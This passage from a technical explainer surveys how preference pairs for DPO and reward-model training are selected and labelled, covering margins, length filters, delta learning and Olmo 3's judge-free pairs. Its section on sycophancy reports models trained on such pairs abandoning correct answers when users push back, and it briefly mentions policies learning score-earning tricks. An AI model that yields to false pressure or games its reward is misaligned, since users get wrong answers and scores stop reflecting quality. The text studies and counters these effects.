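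A standard deviation measures only how widely the candidates' scores are spread. If all the generators are strong, a response two standard deviations below the mean can still be good. Suppose a policy's 400 responses to a prompt have an average quality of 6 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest would score about 3, and a response two standard deviations below the mean would score 4. Now suppose four strong models write responses with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their scores would range from about 7.7 to 8.3, so a judge would find them hard to rank. Replacing one with a weak model's response that scores 4 restores the contrast. The useful rejected response scores about 4 in both cases, although it is far from the worst candidate in the first set and is the worst in the second.

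This explanation fits the published numbers, but neither team tested it directly by varying both the number of samples and the mix of generators.

Ettinger and colleagues also found that adding more coding prompts to the preference data lowered the model's coding scores, apparently because a pair of responses about code doesn't necessarily contain a useful difference in coding ability. More pairs didn't always help either, so the team tuned the size of the dataset.

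### The quality of the preferred response

A better preferred response usually also has a wider margin over the rejected one, so an experiment has to separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues started with the imitation-trained version of Tülu 3 8B and collected five responses from other models for each prompt. A Skywork reward model ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. The researchers then trained the model with DPO on different combinations of preferred and rejected responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The starting model scored 12.7%.

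| Preferred | Rejected | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Using the second-best response instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered performance by 2.9 points, while using the fourth-best instead of the best as the preferred one lowered it by 10.7. Among the five example responses, A over B would be a much better pair than D over E, even though its margin is half as large.

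In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected responses. Widening the average margin from 1.9 to 3.5 points on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 1.4 percentage points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8. They also compared datasets with nearly equal margins, where preferred responses that scored 2.2 and 3.0 points higher raised the win rate by 8.7 and 7.1 percentage points, respectively. Because the margins were nearly equal, the rejected responses in the higher-scoring datasets were better too, so worse rejected responses can't explain the gains.

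These results also help explain why it is reasonable to pair the best response with a random other one. This rule uses the same preferred response as pairing the best with the worst. Khaki and colleagues compared the two rules in 2024 and, according to Pan and colleagues, found that they performed about equally well on several tasks.

The reason may be that much of the training amounted to imitation. Pan and colleagues studied a version of DPO in which the preferred responses are fixed and the policy generates new rejected responses as it trains. They show that, with a small $\beta$, this is almost the same as training the policy to imitate the preferred responses. DPO lowers the probability of each rejected response, but when the policy generates those responses in proportion to their probability, these updates nearly cancel out on average, leaving mostly the updates that raise the probability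 of the preferred response. In their test, plain imitation of the best responses gave a win rate of 35.8%, and this version of DPO gave 37.6%.

Imitation worked this well only because the starting model was weak and the preferred responses were much better than its own. If the policy writes as well as the models that supply the preferred responses, imitating those responses improves it little, and the improvement has to come from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, as with Olmo 3's judge-free pairs. So Pan and colleagues' result is good guidance for a developer whose policy is weaker than those models, but less useful once the policy matches them.

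### Moderate margins and high scores

He and colleagues also found that the quality of the preferred response matters more than the margin, but that large margins gave worse results. They started from the same Tülu 3 model, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses from 0 to 9, and trained on 30,000 pairs at a time. Pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 gave an average benchmark score 1.29 points higher than pairs with a margin of 1, and 5.42 points higher than pairs with a margin of 4 or more. When margins were similar, pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 gave scores 9.35 points higher than those whose preferred response scored 6 or less.

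For the five example responses, these two rules keep the pairs A over B, A over C and A over D. They leave out E, which pairing the best response with the worst would always use.

He and colleagues applied their rules one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs. Moderate margins raised the average by 0.45 points, and higher scores for the preferred responses raised it by another 1.36. Applying the rules in a different order could change these gains, but their relative sizes agree with the separate tests.

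Pan and colleagues saw a slight benefit from the widest margins they tried, while He and colleagues saw a large loss. The two results can't be compared directly because the margins are on different scales. When a judge scores responses out of nine, one that scores four or more points lower than the other probably has an obvious fault, whereas a gap of 4.5 points on a Skywork reward model's scale may be modest. A developer who changes labelers therefore has to choose a new threshold based on how the new labeler's scores are distributed.

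He and colleagues also selected prompts by score variance, and got the best results from prompts whose five responses had a variance of 1.5 or less. The example scores have a variance of 5.2, so this rule would drop the prompt. That seems to contradict Olmo 3's need for contrast, but scores on this scale can't exceed 9, so many of the low-variance prompts may be ones that every model answered well. The rule may therefore work partly by selecting good preferred responses.

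### Which model supplies which side

A selection rule can also make it possible to predict whether a response is labeled preferred or rejected from which model wrote it. He and colleagues compared three ways of pairing a response from the policy's starting model with one from another model. The table gives the average score across three benchmarks for each. The starting model averaged 16.9.

| Pairing | Average score |
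|---|---|
| Either model can supply the preferred response | 29.4 |
| Starting model always preferred | 23.4 |
| Other models always preferred | 15.9 |

When the other models' responses were always preferred, training made the policy slightly worse. He and colleagues suggest that the policy learns superficial signs of where a response came from, and that DPO then suppresses the policy's own way of writing.

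Pairs of this kind can still work. In Pan and colleagues' imitation-like version of DPO, the preferred responses also came from other models and the rejected ones from the policy, and the policy improved a great deal. This was probably because they kept generating new rejected responses during training. The rejected responses changed along with the policy's style, so training didn't keep lowering the probability of text the policy had stopped writing. A developer who samples responses only once should check that each model's responses appear among both the preferred and the rejected ones.

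### Filtering existing labels by margin

Public datasets of human choices usually identify the winner and loser in each pair but include no scores. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on all the pairs and use it to score both responses in each pair. They then train a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest score differences.

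The researchers start from the fact that a single label overstates what is known about a close pair. They calculate that measuring how opinion divides on one pair to within 10 percentage points would take up to 97 labels. When 95% of people agree on a pair, one label is already nearly right.

To check whether small differences indicate doubtful labels, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest.

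They then used reward models trained on 40% to 100% of the data to train policies by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. The table gives the best win rate in percent for each kind of subset.

| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
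| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |

A similar filter raised the win rate of Llama 2 7B trained with DPO from 66.8% to 73.6%. Taking the best of several subset sizes somewhat inflates the filter's results, but the random subsets had the same advantage. The reward models trained on filtered data predicted human choices about as accurately as the others, but they were more confident, giving the two responses in a pair more widely separated scores.

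Keeping 50 to 60% of the pairs worked best overall, and smaller shares generally did worse. Lin and colleagues think that a reward model trained only on the most clear-cut pairs learns an overly simple preference. This helps reconcile their result with the drop in performance that He and colleagues found with large margins. HH-RLHF has many unreliable labels, so dropping the closest pairs removes mistakes, and half of the data still includes many pairs with moderate differences.

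The filter uses only the size of the difference, not its direction, so it also keeps pairs in which the reward model strongly prefers the response that the annotator rejected. Those pairs are the most likely to have a wrong label. The RLTHF method of Xu and colleagues uses signed margins for this reason, and a developer could easily make the same change here.

### Ranking by one criterion after another

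An overall score lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. With UltraFeedback's average, for example, a false response can win if it is otherwise excellent. A developer can prevent this by ranking the criteria by priority and preferring the response that scores higher on the first criterion where the two differ.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built pairs this way from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with six sets of legal passages, three of which contained the passage with the answer. Four models answered each question once per set, using only the passages in that set, which gave 2,400 responses. The AI model GPT-OSS-120B then labeled each response separately.

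When the passages contained the answer, a program compared two responses in this order:

1. A response that attempts an answer beats one that declines.
2. If both attempt one, the response better supported by the passages wins.
3. If they are equally well supported, a correct response beats an incorrect one.
4. If they are equally correct, a complete response beats an incomplete one.

When the passages didn't contain the answer, declining beat attempting, and nothing else counted.

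Four responses form six pairs, so the 600 combinations of question and passages gave 3,600 comparisons. The program discarded the 2,380 ties and kept the other 1,220 pairs.

| Deciding criterion | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Attempting or declining, answer in the passages | 610 |
| Attempting or declining, answer not in the passages | 347 |
| Support in the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

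Whether a response attempted an answer or declined decided the label in 957 pairs, or 78%. A reward model trained on this dataset therefore learns mostly when to answer, and it gets only 56 examples in which legal correctness decided the label. A developer who cares about the lower criteria would have to collect more pairs that those criteria decide.

The strict order can also give odd results. Because support comes before correctness, a wrong answer that the passages fully support ranks above a correct answer with one minor unsupported claim. Averaging the scores would probably favor the correct answer.

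The labels don't depend much on which model supplied them. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with labels from three other AI judges, 91.7% kept the same preferred response and only 1.2% reversed. But the judges could share the same mistakes, and no legal expert checked the labels.

### What to do with ties

Two thirds of the comparisons in the legal dataset were ties, largely because the labels have only a few possible values. If all four models correctly decline to answer, all six comparisons tie and the question yields no preference pairs. Discarding ties shifts a dataset toward prompts on which the models score differently. This is efficient for training, but the remaining prompts no longer reflect how often each kind of request came up.

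Finer scores produce fewer ties, though a difference of a tenth of a point may mean nothing. Tied responses can still differ in quality, as the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference showed. For a tied pair like C and D, a developer could ask the labeler to compare the two directly or use a soft label of 0.5, but it's usually simpler to drop the pair when a better response like A is available as the preferred one. A tie for first place is harder to handle when pairing the best response with the worst, because the developer has to pick one of the two at random or add a second criterion, such as length.

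### Limiting the difference in length

A rule that doesn't use length can still select for it. In Franzone and colleagues' data, refusals averaged 11 or 12 tokens and attempted answers around 100. The preferred response was about nine times as long as the rejected one when an attempt beat a refusal, and about one-ninth as long when a refusal beat an attempt. When both responses were attempted answers, their lengths were nearly equal.

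The researchers rewrote the refusals and the rejected responses to match the length of the preferred ones more closely while keeping their faults. Ministral-8B picked the preferred response in 59.3% of test pairs before training, 61.9% after training on the original legal pairs, and 81.8% after training on the rewritten pairs. The researchers rewrote the test pairs in the same way, so some of this gain may come from the model learning the rewritten style.

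Ettinger and colleagues filtered the preference pairs for Olmo 3 by length instead of rewriting them. AI judges tend to prefer longer responses, and larger models tend to write them, so the preferred response was usually longer in both the judged and the judge-free pairs. A model trained on such pairs becomes wordy. For general chat and multi-turn conversations, they kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They left the other subsets unfiltered because longer answers can help with reasoning.

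The team chose the limit by training models with several limits and comparing their benchmark scores, the length of their answers, and how the answers read to the researchers. Benchmarks alone would have been a poor guide because some reward longer answers.

The limit restricts how much the two responses can differ in length, but not which one is longer. If the preferred response were 80 tokens longer in every pair, all the pairs would pass and length would still predict every label. A fixed limit is also stricter for long responses than for short ones, since it allows a 120-token response to be paired with a 20-token one, but not a 1,150-token response with a 1,000-token one. To check whether length still predicts the label, a developer can count how often the longer response is preferred in the remaining pairs.

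The order of the steps also matters. Suppose A has 450 tokens, B has 380 and E has 120. If the developer pairs the best response with the worst and then applies the limit, the pair A over E fails and the prompt is dropped. Applying the limit first leaves the pair A over B, so the best response is still the preferred one.

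## Pairs labelled by how the responses were made

The selection rules in the previous section all need scores, so an annotator or an AI labeler has to read every response. A developer can skip that step by producing the two responses with different methods, one of which usually gives better results, and deciding in advance to label that method's response as preferred.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | When the label is wrong |
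|---|---|---|
| From a stronger model | From a weaker model | The weaker model happens to write the better answer |
| Written under a good instruction | Written under a bad one | The model ignores the instruction |
| A revision | The original | The revision adds a mistake |
| From a later version of the policy | From an earlier version | Training made the policy worse on that prompt |
| Reaches the correct answer | Reaches a wrong one | The correct answer rests on bad reasoning |

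Nobody checks the individual pairs, so some labels will be wrong. As with AI labels, scattered errors are less dangerous than consistent ones. If the responses made in the two ways also differ in something besides quality, such as length, that difference appears throughout the dataset.

### Instructions, revisions and earlier versions

*RLCD* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, gets both responses from one model. To make pairs about harmlessness, the developer instructs the model to be harmless for one response and harmful for the other. The developer labels the first response as preferred, then uses the pairs in the usual steps of RLAIF.

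The two instructions should make the responses differ as much as possible in the quality the developer wants, and should otherwise be as alike as possible. In the main example of *RLCD*, they differ only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". If the good instruction were a polite paragraph and the bad one a curt line, the preferred responses might be longer and more polite, and the policy would learn length and politeness along with harmlessness.

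When one response is a revision of the other, the two are even more alike. Meta's annotators made such pairs for Llama 3 by editing the response they had just chosen, and a language model can do the editing instead. If the revision corrects only one date in a 200-word answer, the date is nearly all the policy can learn from. The developer can also do the reverse and deliberately add an error to a good response. Either way, the editor's habits can bias what the policy learns. For example, if an editor adds a warning to every answer it revises, the policy learns to add warnings.

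In the EvoLM method, Li and colleagues took the preferred response from the current policy and the rejected one from a version 20 to 100 training steps earlier. They used these pairs to train the model to write rubrics, not to train the policy directly. Shorter or longer gaps between the versions changed the policy's final benchmark average by less than a point.

They also tried two other kinds of pair. In one, the policy was given a rubric when it wrote the preferred response but not when it wrote the rejected one. In the other, the policy was given a good response, predicted the question it answered, and then answered the predicted question. This answer had drifted from the real question and served as the rejected response. Each kind alone gave a final average of 68.6%, compared with 69.3% for pairs of later and earlier responses.

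Labelling later responses as better than earlier ones relies on the policy improving during training. If the policy instead learns a trick that earns high scores without better answers, later responses contain more of the trick, and training rewards rubrics that favor it.

### Delta learning

One way to label a pair is to take the preferred response from a stronger model than the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can improve by training on pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes, as long as the preferred response is better than the rejected one. Imitating the preferred response would not help such a policy and might hurt it.

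The simplest test used a countable quality, the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally averaged 5.9 per response.

| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

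Training the model to imitate responses with three sections lowered the number of sections it wrote, because it had written more than three to begin with. Training it to prefer three sections to two raised the number to 81, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs favoured more sections without setting a limit.

The next tests measured general quality as an average over eight benchmarks. For the top two rows of the table, Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. For the bottom row, the preferred responses were Llama 3.1 8B's own and the rejected ones came from Llama 3.2 3B.

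| Policy and pairs | Before training | Imitating preferred responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, weak UltraFeedback pairs | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak UltraFeedback pairs | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own responses over a smaller model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The gains are small, but in the last experiment the policy itself wrote every preferred response, and reversing those labels lowered the average to 63.2. Only that experiment used no judge, since UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4.

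In the largest test, Geng and colleagues replaced the judged pairs used to train Tülu 3. Many of the original responses came from models with about 70 billion parameters, and having GPT-4o rate them cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts and the starting model, but generated all the responses with small models from one family and labelled the larger model's response as preferred. When the preferred responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model, generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The averages here cover eleven benchmarks.

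| Pairs | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | several models | 63.0 |

The best judge-free pairs did as well as the judged ones. Their 0.4-point lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2.0, and both trained models average 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks. The result also held for another starting model, OLMo 2 7B, which reached 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with its own judged dataset.

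Model size was a fairly accurate guide to quality. When GPT-4o judged the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, it agreed with the size-based label 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9, so switching to its labels where it disagreed brought no overall benefit.

### Why a pair can teach when imitation doesn't

A policy trained to imitate a response learns its faults too, so a policy that already writes better responses gets worse. With a preference pair, what the two responses share largely cancels out, and the policy learns from the difference.

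Suppose a policy double-checks its arithmetic in 50% of its answers, while the stronger generator does so in 30% and the weaker one in 10%. Imitating the stronger generator moves the policy from 50% toward 30%. The formula for a perfectly trained DPO policy, given in the section on candidate responses, instead uses the ratio of the two generators' probabilities. If the responses differ only in whether they double-check the arithmetic and $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the weight of checked answers by 3 (0.3 / 0.1) and the weight of unchecked ones by about 0.78 (0.7 / 0.9). This raises the odds of checking from 1:1 to about 3.9:1, so the policy now checks about 79% of its answers.

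Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. The cosine of that angle, $\alpha$, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. A student learns to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker teacher, $\theta_r$. On average, training moves the student in the direction

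$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The component of this movement in the right direction is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the stronger teacher is more accurate, even if both are bad. For example, teachers with cosines of −0.1 and −0.3 both do worse than chance, but that component is still 0.2.

The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' mistakes. Some amount of training improves the student if

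$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine, and $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's existing mistakes. When the space has many dimensions, random mistakes rarely line up, so $s$ is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs will improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training has to stop early enough, though, because with longer training the student also learns the teachers' mistakes.

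That calculation depends heavily on drawing the teachers at random. Two real language models have consistent habits, and a difference in habits doesn't average out as random mistakes do.

### How strong the generators need to be

Geng and colleagues tested how much the gap matters using 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The trained policy improved as the average rating gap between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Using a stronger model to write the preferred responses helped little once that model was about as good as the policy. Training on pairs with preferred responses from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the policy more than training it to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model.

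Two of the pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse. The rejected responses in those pairs were far better than anything the policy wrote, so training against them may have discouraged good behavior.

These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the preferred response mattered most. Both teams started from the same Tülu 3 model, so their AlpacaEval 2.0 results can be roughly compared. Pan and colleagues' best pairs raised the model's win rate from 12.7% to 36.5%. The pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised it from 12.2% to 36.1%, but with more than six times as many prompts. Perhaps many mediocre pairs can work as well as a smaller number of good ones, though neither team tested this.

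### Olmo 3's judge-free pairs

The Allen Institute used delta learning for Olmo 3 with a much wider gap between the models. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses, and Qwen3 0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected ones. The table shows results for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model that answers without long reasoning. The average covers nine benchmarks, including the four shown. BBH consists of difficult reasoning tasks, and IFEval tests instruction following.

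| Pairs | Average | MATH | BBH | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Judged | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Judge-free | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The judged pairs here are the team's best set, in which the rejected response was always the worst one. The two kinds of pair reached almost the same average. The judge-free pairs improved mathematics scores far more, but they lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points, a loss that the judged pairs largely prevented. About two thirds of the combination's lead over the judge-free pairs comes from BBH. On the other eight benchmarks, the lead averages 1 point.

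For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the team used only judge-free pairs, because few open models have public reasoning and a judge would have had little to choose from. Training the policy to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning lowered its average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B is much stronger and scores 83.2. Pairing the same responses with those of Qwen3 0.6B raised the policy's average to 72.9. The team suspects that imitation failed because the policy had already learned from better examples.

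The advantage lasted through the next stage of training. After reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable problems, the model that had first been trained on pairs averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for the model that had not.

### Correct answers against wrong ones

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs labelled by their final answers. It starts with 16,500 mathematics problems for which DeepSeek-R1 had produced at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. Requiring both excludes problems that a generator always or never solves.

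They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model on these pairs and compared the result with delta learning. For delta learning, a 7-billion-parameter s1 model wrote the preferred responses and a 3-billion-parameter s1 model wrote the rejected ones, and nobody checked the answers. Both datasets improved the policy by similar amounts, although DeepSeek-R1 is far stronger than either s1 model. Imitating the larger s1 model made the policy worse.

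Lee, Zhou and colleagues then tested how much correctness contributes. They had one model, Nemotron 4B, attempt 3,500 problems and built pairs in all four combinations: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. The policy scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training. Every combination raised the score, even the one that preferred incorrect answers to correct ones. Scores after training ranged from 71.9% for incorrect over incorrect to 73.0% for correct over incorrect.

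They conclude that most of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. These pairs don't establish that, though it may be true. The same model wrote both responses, and when both are correct or both incorrect, nothing in the procedure makes the preferred one better reasoned. Some of the gain may come from DPO training on this kind of text, whichever response is preferred. However, Geng and colleagues saw no such effect in their own controls, where equal pairs changed almost nothing and reversed pairs made the model worse. The safest reading is that labeling by correctness added about a point here, where the policy already solved most of the problems and had little room for a larger gain.

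Another experiment tested the quality of the reasoning more directly. For all 16,500 problems, a 32-billion-parameter s1 model wrote the preferred response and the 3-billion one wrote the rejected response. An AI labeler, GPT-OSS-120B, rated each response from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning, such as whether it used the facts given in the problem and whether each step followed from the one before. The researchers then trained only on the pairs whose ratings differed most on one aspect. The policy reached 60% on hard mathematics problems when trained on all 16,500 pairs, and came within 0.65 points of that when trained on 5,000 pairs chosen this way. The difference in how well the steps followed from each other was the most reliable basis for choosing pairs.

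This reduces training but not labeling, since the labeler has to read all 16,500 pairs to find the best 5,000. The main comparison is with the full set rather than with 5,000 random pairs, so it's hard to say how much the selection itself helped.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues widened the gap in strength between the models that wrote the two responses by keeping the rejected responses fixed and taking the preferred ones from increasingly strong models. The pairs were about mathematics, but mathematics scores barely changed, while scores in science and programming rose steadily.

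### The case against a single pair of generators

If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the policy can lower its training loss by learning to tell the two models apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how easy it is to tell them apart. For any spurious feature, such as the use of bullet points, let $p_c$ be the share of the preferred model's responses that have it and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's. Someone who sees only this feature guesses that the response with bullet points is the preferred one, and chooses at random if both responses have them or neither does.

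With rates of 80% and 30%, there are four cases:

| Which response has bullet points | Probability | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.07 |

The guesses are right 75% of the time. In general, if the guesser knows which model uses the feature more, the accuracy is

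$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_c - p_r|}{2}$$

The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so making more of them doesn't help. An overall average can also hide the problem. Suppose the preferred model uses bullet points in 80% of mathematics answers and 30% of coding answers, while the rejected model uses them in 30% and 80%. If the dataset has equal numbers of each subject, both models use bullet points 55% of the time overall, but within each subject their use still predicts the label with 75% accuracy. The policy can learn this pattern because the prompt indicates the subject.

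Using a judge that can prefer either model's response weakens the connection between the models' habits and the label. Suppose one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%. If the first model's response is always preferred, the gap in bullet-point use between preferred and rejected responses is 50 percentage points. If it wins only 60% of comparisons and the judge ignores bullet points, the gap shrinks to 10 points, and bullet points predict the label with only 55% accuracy. A larger pool of generators can have a similar effect, because the preferred responses no longer share one model's habits. Neither remedy works for a feature that is correlated with quality across models. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

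To test the idea, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, which used many generators and a judge, and wrote new responses to its prompts. Each new dataset used a single pair of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 or Gemma 2 family, and the larger model's response was always labelled as preferred. OLMo 2 1B averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks before preference training. Training on the original dataset raised this by 4.80 points, while training on the new datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also improved when trained on the original dataset. When trained on responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, three of them got worse, and the other three stayed the same or gained much less.

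During training, policies trained on the single pairs separated preferred from rejected responses much more accurately than policies trained on the original data, but their benchmark scores didn't improve correspondingly. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, the preferred response was longer 81 to 87% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias, so Curci and colleagues trained a small classifier on formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems. It scored 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair of models, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

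These findings are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The original dataset differs from the single pairs in its judge, its number of generators and the quality of its responses. The researchers also never removed the formatting differences to see whether the scores recovered. They did vary the number of generators without adding a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers and took each preferred response from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table shows how far each policy's average rose above its starting point.

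| Policy | Single pairs (average) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Three of the four policies gained more from the larger pool, though still much less than from the judged data. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers sorted the models into tiers by their scores on three benchmarks that they also used to test the policies.

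### Why Olmo 3 found otherwise

Curci and colleagues found that single pairs were nearly useless, while Geng and colleagues and the Olmo 3 team found them as good as judged pairs. The closest comparison is between the two teams that used OLMo 2. Its 7-billion-parameter version gained 5.0 points from single-pair data, while the 1-billion version lost 0.14. The larger policy may learn better from differences in quality, and the smaller one may learn from formatting instead. But the generators also differed, and Curci and colleagues trained some policies as large as Geng and colleagues'.

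The choice of benchmarks explains some of the disagreement. Judged pairs gave a higher IFEval score than single pairs in every direct comparison: 80.4 against 78.6 for Tülu 3, 72.3 against 71.5 for OLMo 2 7B, and 82.3 against 78.6 for Olmo 3. The test of OLMo 2 1B used only four benchmarks, which included IFEval but not AlpacaEval, where single pairs helped Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 a lot.

The amount of training may also matter. Curci and colleagues trained every policy for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each. When the Olmo 3 team varied the number of judge-free pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic-puzzle test stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then declined. The theory of delta learning would predict this pattern for a policy that starts to absorb its teachers' habits. The team's limit on length differences in chat pairs may also have made the generators harder to tell apart.

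No published experiment changes these factors one at a time. For now, a developer who wants to use pairs labelled without a judge has good reason to check first whether a simple classifier can identify the preferred responses from their length and formatting, and to mix these pairs with judged ones, as the Olmo 3 team did.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

A policy can pick up more serious habits from its generators than using bullet points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces one such habit through the training of Olmo 3 7B. The researchers asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then pushed back in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it admit its mistake. They counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

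| Training | Switches to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12 |
| DPO on the full preference data | 32 |
| DPO on the judge-free pairs only | 35 |
| DPO on the judge-free pairs with labels reversed | 0.6 |

Training on the judged pairs alone caused less than half the increase that training on the full data did. Imitating the preferred responses from the full data also caused less than half, so the contrast between the responses in each pair matters. Six other methods that learn from this contrast raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. Reversing the labels trains the policy to write like the much weaker model, so it isn't a practical fix.

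People's mild preference for agreement can't explain the effect of the judge-free pairs, because no person or judge labeled them. The researchers attribute the effect to differences between the models that generated the responses. Qwen3 32B gives way under pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO amplifies such ratios, as in the example of double-checked arithmetic. They trained 15 policies on responses from different pairs of models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the policies became. Larger models in a family are usually also more sycophantic, so some of this relationship could reflect another difference between large and small models.

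The result is troubling because the data look harmless. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of them. An AI labeler found explicit agreement with the user's stance in about 6% of both preferred and rejected responses. When exactly one of the two responses accepted a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so the pairs appear to train the policy not to agree with false claims.

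Dropping as many as 60,000 individual examples hardly affected sycophancy. The researchers chose which to drop by comparing the model's internal activity on each pair with the change that DPO had made to its behavior. In earlier work, dropping 30,000 examples chosen by the same method had removed 63% of a different unwanted behavior. Training on the 25,000 judge-free pairs that seemed most likely to cause sycophancy raised the rate by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random ones. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, and a policy needed about 75,000 pairs to reach the full effect.

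The pattern also appeared in Tülu 3. Its original judged pairs slightly lowered sycophancy, but the sycophancy rate more than doubled when the researchers replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. They recommend using generators that are about equally sycophantic, which in practice means letting a judge choose from a large pool. A developer who prefers a single pair of models can run both through the same behavior tests before generating any data. A large gap on any test is a warning sign that the developer would probably miss by inspecting only the finished pairs.

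## What training does with the pairs, and with wrong labels

For each pair, training computes a number called the loss, which is large when the model's ranking of the two responses doesn't match the label. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The formula for the loss therefore determines how much damage one wrong label can do.

### The two losses

For a reward model, the loss on one pair is

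$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}(r_w - r_l)$$

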